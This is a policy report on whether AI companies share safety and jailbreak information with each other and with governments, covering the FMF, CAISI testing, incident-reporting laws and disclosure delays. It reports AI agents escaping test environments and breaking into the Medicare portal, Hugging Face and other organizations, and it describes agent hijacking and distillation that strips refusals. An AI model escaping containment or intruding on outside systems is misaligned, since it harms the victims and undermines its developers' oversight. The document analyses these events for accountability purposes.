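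The update is credible because the FMF would take a risk by inventing exchanges that employees of six companies could deny. But it gives no example of a flaw, a fix or a date, and the companies whose conduct it describes fund the FMF. In its May 2026 brief, the FMF claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without naming one. It also wrote that members had "piloted" the sharing as a first step, which suggests that the FMF still regarded the system as something of a trial 14 months after they signed.

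The FMF had four plans in February:

- to start a pilot in which organizations outside the FMF share information voluntarily, beginning with other frontier AI companies;
- to build further secure channels among industry, governments and others "as needed";
- to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish;
- to make its methods compatible with other systems, including those for reporting incidents.

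There is no public sign that the pilot has begun. In May the FMF was "working to expand" the system to other companies, and in June Meserole described an agreement among members only. As of 10 September, the FMF's publication list included no announcement of a pilot. The FMF could have started one without announcing it, but a developer that wanted to join would have no published way to apply.

The words "as needed" are loose, given that the 2023 mandate named governments alongside companies. By May the FMF's aim was to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Meserole argued in his testimony for strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones, and many developers already deal with the US government directly. Using existing channels may be more efficient, but it leaves the FMF without the government channel that its founders described.

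The FMF has since drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could make warnings easier to act on. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it applies to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one a score from zero to three on four points:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
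- how easy it is to use;
- how easy it is to discover.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The first point matters most and limits how much the others count. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero on it, because criminals already sell that service. A jailbreak that leaves a model about as capable as it would be without safeguards scores three.

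With this scale, a security team at Amazon could tell from OpenAI's rating how urgently to respond. But the scale is still a draft, open for comment until 21 December, and the FMF advises companies not to rely on it before then. It also doesn't cover biological weapons, although OpenAI and Anthropic pay their largest jailbreak rewards for jailbreaks on that subject.

### What the FMF keeps secret

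Several basic facts about the agreement are missing from the FMF's public record:

- its text;
- how many items members have shared;
- which members shared them, and which only received;
- whether a member ever has a duty to share, though "voluntary" suggests not;
- the penalty, if any, for leaking information or misusing it;
- any named flaw that one member fixed because another warned it.

Some of this secrecy is necessary. A repository of working jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker, and a group that learned which of its network addresses the companies had recognized would change them. Naming contributors could also backfire, because if the FMF published a count of each company's contributions, the most candid member would appear to have the most dangerous models. The FMF warns in its May brief that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties,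 legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

Antitrust law gives companies another reason for caution. Lawyers usually advise competitors to tightly control what they tell one another, because records of private meetings can become evidence in a lawsuit. But this is a better argument for limiting what members discuss than for keeping their agreement secret. Publishing it could even help them, since regulators and customers could see that it doesn't cover prices or release dates.

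Publishing other facts would give attackers little or no help. The FMF could publish the agreement with any technical details removed, the number of items shared each year in each category, and how many of the six members contributed, without naming them. It could also say how long members typically wait before sharing a flaw and how often a recipient changed its safeguards as a result. Google already publishes how many AI flaws outsiders report and how many of those reports lead to action, without explaining how the attacks work.

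The number of changes would be the most informative figure. Counts of shared items are easy to inflate, because a repository of 5,000 prompts could count as one item or as 5,000.

An outside auditor could check facts that are too sensitive to publish by inspecting the FMF's records. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) describes this option for AI companies in general. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues that companies could disclose most of the information of greatest public interest without harming their competitiveness, if they did so appropriately. She adds that an auditor can check sensitive material on a company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. Her examples are test results and companies' reasons for thinking their models are safe enough, not exchanges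 between competitors, but the same method would work for those exchanges. The auditor could confirm, for example, that one company sent another a jailbreak in March and that the recipient had blocked it by April, without revealing the prompt or either company's name.

### Sharing to stop the copying of models

The most specific public example of sharing through the FMF concerns a threat to the members' own business. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

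To copy a stronger model's skill at writing software, a company can open accounts with the model's developer, ask the model to solve many thousands of programming problems, and train its own model on the solutions. Engineers call this *distillation*. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor distills their models in violation of their terms of use. They call this adversarial distillation.

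Toner cites a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its models through more than 16 million exchanges from over 24,000 accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach, so a developer has to look for patterns across many accounts. If a copier divides the work among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each developer has less evidence of the pattern. They may recognize the same operator if they compare suspicious accounts.

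Developers also need to avoid blocking innocent customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes people trying to copy a model by asking it to set out its reasoning step by step, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. A mathematics teacher might make both requests. The FMF acknowledges that every method on its list can have benign uses.

The companies have an obvious commercial motive, since they fear that cheaper imitations will take their customers. US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs the companies billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person who spoke anonymously to the press. If this were the only motive, the sharing would have little to do with commitment 2, which is about safety risks rather than lost revenue.

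The FMF argues that a copy can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, someone can train a model on thousands of Claude's programming solutions and leave out every example in which Claude refuses to write malicious code. Meserole adds that when the copier releases such a model openly, attackers can use it with no safeguards to stop them. An article in Just Security raises a different concern, that copied abilities could reach the Chinese military and intelligence services.

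Both motives are probably real, but the evidence for the safety benefit is incomplete. A company that copies a model can add its own safeguards, so the danger depends partly on whether it does. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent also won't supply that explanation as training data, although its general skill in chemistry may still transfer. Toner thinks distillation probably isn't the main reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones, and notes that public information doesn't show how much it helps them. If they would reach similar abilities a few months later anyway, stopping the copying would mostly delay the danger rather than prevent it.

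Safeguards matter most for a few abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Sharing information fits the purpose of commitment 2 when it helps developers protect those abilities, but not when it only stops a competitor from building a cheap translation tool. The same list of suspicious accounts could be used for either purpose.

It is also unclear whether the three companies are relying on the March 2025 agreement. Copiers who open accounts under false names might count as a "threat", since that category covers unauthorized access. But members may use shared information only for safety and security, and blocking a business rival would be hard to justify under that rule.

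The accusations also complicate any plan to include more developers. DeepSeek's users would benefit from a warning about a transferable jailbreak, but OpenAI is unlikely to want to send attacks on its own models to a company it accuses of copying them.

### Antitrust limits

This exchange among the three companies is limited. People familiar with it told reporters that the companies were unsure what antitrust rules allow them to share and wanted clearer government guidance. Meserole also asked Congress in June for guidance on antitrust law and on export controls, which restrict the transfer of some technologies abroad.

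US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain competition, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers. Sending a rival a jailbreak is very different from such an agreement, because the rival still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and how much to charge. Sharing information about a capability of concern carries more legal risk, because it may reveal what a company is about to launch. An agreement to release models more slowly carries the greatest risk, even if the companies make it for safety reasons.

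In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate the pace of AI progress. He acknowledged that this could breach antitrust law and that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. That lawsuit is about pace and does not show that sharing jailbreaks is illegal, but it may make company lawyers more nervous about any meeting between competitors.

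The White House may have reduced the antitrust risk a little. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord under which they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this clause could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. That is far from certain, because the clause covers standards and doesn't mention sharing flaws, and private parties can bring antitrust cases even if the president approves of the meetings. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the FMF, did not sign.

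### Tests of each other's models

Developers can also learn about flaws by testing one another's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer factual questions when unsure, in up to 70% of cases in some tests.

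These tests gave the public much more to check than the FMF has, including who tested which models and what weaknesses they found. The companies evidently thought they could name a competitor's flaws without publishing instructions for exploiting them. But the exchange involved only two developers, and neither promised to repeat it with every new model.

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon make the arrangement more formal. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), they are negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behavior. Neither company would keep the data it collected, which should ease any fear that a tester might train its own model on the answers. As of 22 September, they had not completed the agreement.

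The proposed tests would cover models that are already on sale, so users could encounter a flaw before the other company found it. The reported terms also don't mention publishing the results. If the companies don't publish them, outsiders will learn less than they did in 2025.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new organization, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had discussed such a body before Amodei called for coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through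 which the US brokerage industry regulates itself.

The body does not appear to exist yet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. By early October, the companies had not announced a launch, and no major news organization had reported one.

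*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, and that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers. Its reported tasks don't include passing information about flaws from one developer to another. Rules on incidents could make developers disclose attacks that have already caused harm, but they might not cover a jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it.

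The new body would spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan. If these include the 2023 pledges, the body could define what "work toward" sharing requires under commitment 2, such as telling other developers about a universal jailbreak within a fixed number of days. There is no report that anyone has proposed this.

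Membership is unsettled too. 李 reports that the organizers don't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and asks who will write the rules and whose interests the rules will protect. Cohere signed the White House commitments but doesn't belong to the FMF, so larger competitors already decide whether a warning about a shared flaw reaches it.

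## Sharing with governments

The 2023 pledge on sharing information covers governments as well as companies. The FMF has no channel to governments yet, so governments get most of their information from individual developers. Some developers let government staff test their models under voluntary agreements. Some also notify governments when something goes wrong, which the law now requires in a few places.

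### Sharing, reporting and response

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse:

- *Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and others, usually before anything has gone wrong.
- *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to a designated authority that an event meeting a set definition has occurred. It goes one way, and usually a law requires it.
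- *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, which the developer's own staff normally lead.

A developer that finds its unreleased model is unexpectedly good at breaking into hospital software, and briefs the health ministry, is sharing information. If the model later breaks into a real hospital, the developer's notice to the authorities is an incident report, and shutting the model down is part of the response.

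Commitment 2 covers information sharing. It names no authority, triggering event or deadline, so it can't work as a reporting rule. It also doesn't mention response. The FMF's example of sharing with a government is a developer briefing an agency on a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from its red-teaming, which is close to what the pledge's heading describes.

The pledge covers serious incidents whatever a company calls them, though. For example, a model that breaks into a hospital's computers has shown a dangerous capability, which is one of the subjects listed in the pledge's heading. The pledge applies whether or not any law requires a report.

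The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The distinction between mandatory and voluntary reporting matters most for events that fall short of a legal definition of an incident. The FMF wants those definitions to be narrow, because an authority that receives too many reports may overlook the serious ones. It thinks near misses and other early warnings should be shared voluntarily. This is a reasonable position, although the FMF's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports. It also means that if a developer chooses not to share a near miss, no government hears of it.

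### Testing agreements with the US and UK governments

The main voluntary channel in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements with it in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it but left its main work much the same, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported.

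On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. At least four of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments therefore have an agreement with CAISI. The announcement doesn't mention Amazon or Meta, which belong to the FMF.

The office has since changed its name again. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By late November, NIST's page for the office was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and still listed voluntary agreements as part of the office's remit.

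Under the agreements, CAISI's staff test models before and after release. Developers often give them versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. Without those refusals, they can measure what an attacker would gain from a universal jailbreak. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

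CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Like the FMF's agreement, this focus leaves out flaws such as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a painkiller.

By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST gave the total without listing the models, the flaws or the fixes. CAISI does publish some assessments, including one of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June for anyone to download. Publishing an assessment of an openly available model does not reveal a partner's confidential information. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what American developers choose to say about their own tests.

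These agreements satisfy the pledge better than membership of a forum does, since a government learns something about real models. But information about flaws may go mainly from governments to developers, the reverse of what was pledged. Government testers find weaknesses in a model that a developer has given them, then report them to the developer. NIST says that the agreements "support information-sharing", but doesn't say whether a developer must tell CAISI about a universal jailbreak found by its own staff or an outside researcher. A company could cooperate fully with every test without disclosing any of the flaws it already knew about.

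### Flaws that government testers found

OpenAI has provided the clearest public evidence that this testing leads to fixes. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began trying to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent.

The two sides met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers access to systems the public can't see and set up special configurations for probing particular weaknesses. The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which relays OpenAI's account, the work improved monitoring, product configuration and OpenAI's enforcement of its policies.

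Some of the failures would have been harder for an outside attacker to reproduce, because the testers had inside help. That makes those failures less alarming, but such help is also why a government can find flaws that a bounty hunter with an ordinary account can't.

OpenAI described a more specific case in its September 2025 update. CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers first thought nobody could exploit. CAISI's testers then combined the holes with an attack that hijacked the agent. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day.

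That speed is impressive, but part of the problem was ordinary software, whereas the biological safeguards took repeated rounds of testing. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which had more reason to publicize successful repairs than to mention any flaws it left unfixed.

### The planned US center for AI threat information

Each testing agreement connects one developer to one government office. Banks and electricity companies use information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which members of an industry exchange warnings about attacks with one another and with the government. If criminals start sending one bank a new kind of fraudulent payment request, its competitors can watch for it the same day.

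In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he didn't know when it would be finished. There is no public sign that the center has opened since.

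On 14 July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse would reduce duplicate scanning and send defenders prioritized information about threats and fixes.

Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI systems find in other software, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. If Claude and GPT both discover the same flaw in a program that hospitals use to schedule operations, Gold Eagle's engineers can confirm it once, decide how urgent it is and tell the company that makes the program. They use the same Carnegie Mellon system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. But nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Gold Eagle would accept reports of flaws in the AI systems themselves, such as a jailbreak that gets Claude to explain how to make a nerve agent.

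*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary and that the White House declined to name the companies taking part. The June executive order that created Gold Eagle also calls for a system through which developers would submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. This could give governments information about capabilities early enough to use it. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) still described this part of the order as developing.

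Companies also worry about what happens to information once they hand it over. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but Congress keeps extending it for short periods. K&L Gates warned that it would expire at the end of September 2026, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described it as near expiry again in November. Even while in force, the law may give little protection to a developer that wants to share a biological jailbreak, because it is about cyber threats.

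A developer may also hesitate to share risk information because the government can act on it. Gold reports that the administration had already used export controls, since lifted, to restrict an Anthropic model and had asked OpenAI to limit a release. Those powers may be necessary, but they give a company's lawyers a reason to ask whether a voluntary briefing could delay its next product.

### The Australian Medicare portal

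Three sets of incidents in 2026 show how quickly developers told governments about serious problems when they had no clear duty to do so. The best documented began on 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia).

An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching public medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

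OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing the address that members of the public use to report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

The email described a "security vulnerability" that had let a model run instructions on the server without an account or password. It said the model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information, and offered to brief the agency.

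Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it the same day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber defense agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

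Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced the breach in New York. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all." In October, OpenAI admitted its response was "not good enough".

Almost twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. For nearly eight of those weeks, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least four weeks without telling the agency.

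OpenAI may have had a good reason for taking those four weeks. Its review covered an enormous number of runs and found activity on several Australian government websites and services, so its staff may have wanted to understand all of it before they contacted anyone. The FMF also advises governments not to set reporting deadlines so short that companies have to guess at causes.

But OpenAI didn't need to know the cause before warning Services Australia. By 12 August it had evidence that anyone on the internet could run commands on a government server without a password. A short message with a contact number would have let Services Australia close the hole while OpenAI finished its analysis. OpenAI aims to acknowledge outsiders' security reports within three business days, but it took about a month to send its own report to Services Australia.

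Using a public address for reporting flaws made things worse. An address suited to a student who notices that a website leaks receipts is a poor way to tell a government that a company's own system has broken into government systems. The phrase "security vulnerability" hardly conveys that either. Services Australia was slow as well, which supports the FMF's warning that a reporting channel is no use without staff to act on the reports. Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

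Commitment 2 sets no deadline, so OpenAI didn't break its wording by waiting. But the delay went against the pledge's purpose, which is to let governments act on what companies know. On the broad reading, OpenAI fell well short in this case, because Australia could do nothing about a flaw OpenAI had known about for weeks.

### Hugging Face and Anthropic's July disclosure

Governments heard sooner about the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but the victim was the first to tell them. In mid-July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

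OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July, according to its technical report. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. A spokesperson then told Bloomberg that the company had informed law enforcement and other government authorities, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*. An unnamed source said that OpenAI had been in touch with US authorities since it discovered the breach.

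If that is right, OpenAI told the government within a day or two, which is about as fast as anyone could ask. But outsiders have only the company's word and one anonymous source to go on. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company didn't say which agencies it had told or when, and that the FBI declined to comment.

An earlier warning could have been more useful. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. No law required OpenAI to tell a government about the containment failure before anyone suffered harm, and there is no public sign that it did so at the time. The FMF would leave sharing near misses like this one voluntary,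 and commitment 2 covers this kind of risk information.

Less is known about Anthropic. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. No public account seems to name a government that Anthropic told or give a date. Anthropic may have informed several governments privately, or it may have told the three organizations and left them to inform governments.

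*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that policymakers' knowledge of the attack depended on voluntary disclosure. It urges Congress to ask OpenAI what internal rules, if any, it has on when staff must report an incident to the government. The same question applies to Anthropic. A company with such a rule could publish it without revealing anything about its models, and readers could then compare the rule with what happened.

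In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to make recommendations and will review how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. In November its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. CISA, which helps to run Gold Eagle and has spoken for the unfinished ISAC, isn't on the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

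### What the law now requires

Legislators have started to make some of this sharing compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the deadlines.

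| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury after someone gets at a model's weights or the developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Reports are exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymized summaries from 2027 |
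| New York RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably close to California's, which served as the model for the final text |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The Act says "without undue delay"; the code gives 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

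SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

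Another duty in the same law is closer to the 2023 pledge. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, even if no accident has happened. A developer that finds its unreleased model can escape from test environments might have to tell California in the next summary, if it judges the risk to be catastrophic.

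The European code addresses the FMF's worry about hasty reports by splitting each report into stages. A developer sends a short first report by the deadline, updates it while the incident continues, and sends a final version after resolving it. This lets a company warn of an incident before it is ready to explain it.

### Whether these laws would have covered the 2026 incidents

The legal definitions depend heavily on physical harm, and nobody died or was injured in the Medicare or Hugging Face cases. LawAI, a legal research group, found it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach triggered mandatory disclosure under the three state laws, but Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover it.

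The clause about deception is the best argument that SB 53 covers the incident. OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to contain them, which could count as subverting the company's controls. But the clause requires the model to deceive its developer, and breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deception. The behavior must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company's lawyers could plausibly decide that a break-in at one startup doesn't qualify.

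European law has a different gap. Its duties apply to models that a developer has put on the market, so, as The Next Web notes, they may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

If the laws had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, had its law been in force. But those reports would have gone to state officials. Neither law requires a developer to tell a foreign agency about a security flaw in the agency's server. California could pass on a warning, but that would add a step and depend on someone there seeing why it was urgent.

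In August, OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches fit that description. The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, doesn't require developers to tell the third party. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's review eventually found the breach, but four weeks passed before OpenAI disclosed it.

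Australia's government now has more support for its own AI safety legislation, planned for 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, suggests that the state's decisions may also influence other governments.

### Whether any of these laws ends the pledge

The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. None of these laws meets that test for the commitments as a whole. New York's isn't in force yet, and California's covers risk frameworks, transparency reports and incidents but doesn't require companies to reward outsiders for finding flaws. The EU's rules cover the most ground, and a company might argue that they replace several of the pledges in Europe, but they seem unlikely to release it from what it promised the US government about the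 rest of the world.

A company could argue more narrowly that only the part of commitment 2 about governments has lapsed, because the law now specifies what it must report. The argument works for incidents that meet a legal definition, since a binding duty with a deadline is stronger than a promise to "work toward" sharing. It fails for almost everything else in the pledge, because the reporting rules apply after serious harm or, in California, after certain kinds of deception, and they don't require a developer to warn its competitors.

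If a microbiologist finds a universal jailbreak for questions about pathogens and reports it to the developer before anyone has used it, there has been no harm and no incident. California might get some indication of the flaw in a quarterly summary. Otherwise, these reporting rules give no government a legal right to be told about it, and the 2023 pledge is still the main reason for a developer to tell one.

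## What outsiders can check, and how the companies score

No government office checks whether the companies are keeping their 2023 pledges, so the only scores come from outsiders. The most thorough are from Wang and colleagues, who graded all sixteen signatories on all eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Companies averaged 34.4% on commitment 4, which covers outside reporting, and eight of them scored zero. They averaged 53% on commitment 2, which covers information sharing.

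Both averages are poor guides to who kept the pledges. The score for outside reporting is too low, and the score for information sharing is too high because companies earned much of it through memberships and none of it through a known exchange with another company.

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two of them on outside reporting and four on information sharing. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. The scorers read policies, technical reports and bounty rules, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed.

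Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole group settled the rest. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They attribute many disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. The 75.6% covers all eight commitments, so the rate for the two discussed here could be higher or lower.

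The table gives the results for the two pledges.

| Indicator | Companies with the point | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a bounty, contest or prize | 4 (25%) | Anthropic, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Included AI in an existing bounty | 7 (43.8%) | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Shares information with companies | 9 (56.3%) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Scale AI |
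| Shares information with governments | 2 (12.5%) | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Belongs to a forum | 16 (100%) | All |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 (43.8%) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI |

### Outside reporting: eight companies of sixteen

The 34.4% for outside reporting is 11 points out of a possible 32, with two available to each of the sixteen companies. Three companies earned both points, and Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta earned one each. Since the pledge required only one of the two, eight companies had met the narrow reading by the end of 2024.

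All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are among the eight. The six earned 9 of their 12 possible points, while the other ten signatories earned 2 of 20. Those two points went to Adobe, which had extended its bounty to its image generator Firefly, and Inflection, which had invited security researchers to a closed pilot. IBM scored zero but now has a private bounty for its Granite models, so nine signatories have had a bounty covering AI at some time.

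Three companies got full marks, and at least one of them was scored generously. For the first point, Wang and colleagues required a bounty that rewarded reports of safety issues as well as vulnerabilities, and they didn't count company-wide programs. OpenAI earned that point for its April 2023 security bounty, which seems to fail both conditions. It earned the second point because the same bounty included "model issues". This doesn't affect the narrow reading, where one point is enough, but it means that a score of 100% doesn't show that a company paid for reports of jailbreaks.

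Far fewer than eight companies passed on the broad reading. Of the eight, only Anthropic clearly had a program that paid for reports of unsafe behavior at the end of 2024.

The eight zeros cover very different situations. The scorers found nothing relevant for IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI. Scale AI had put up a prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions, but the scorers decided that this did not encourage people to report weaknesses. The other four companies ran bounties that didn't clearly cover AI:

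- Apple had extended its bounty to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process AI requests from its devices. The scorers decided that this didn't bring AI systems into the program.
- Cohere had an invitation-only bounty on Bugcrowd but published too little about it for the scorers to judge.
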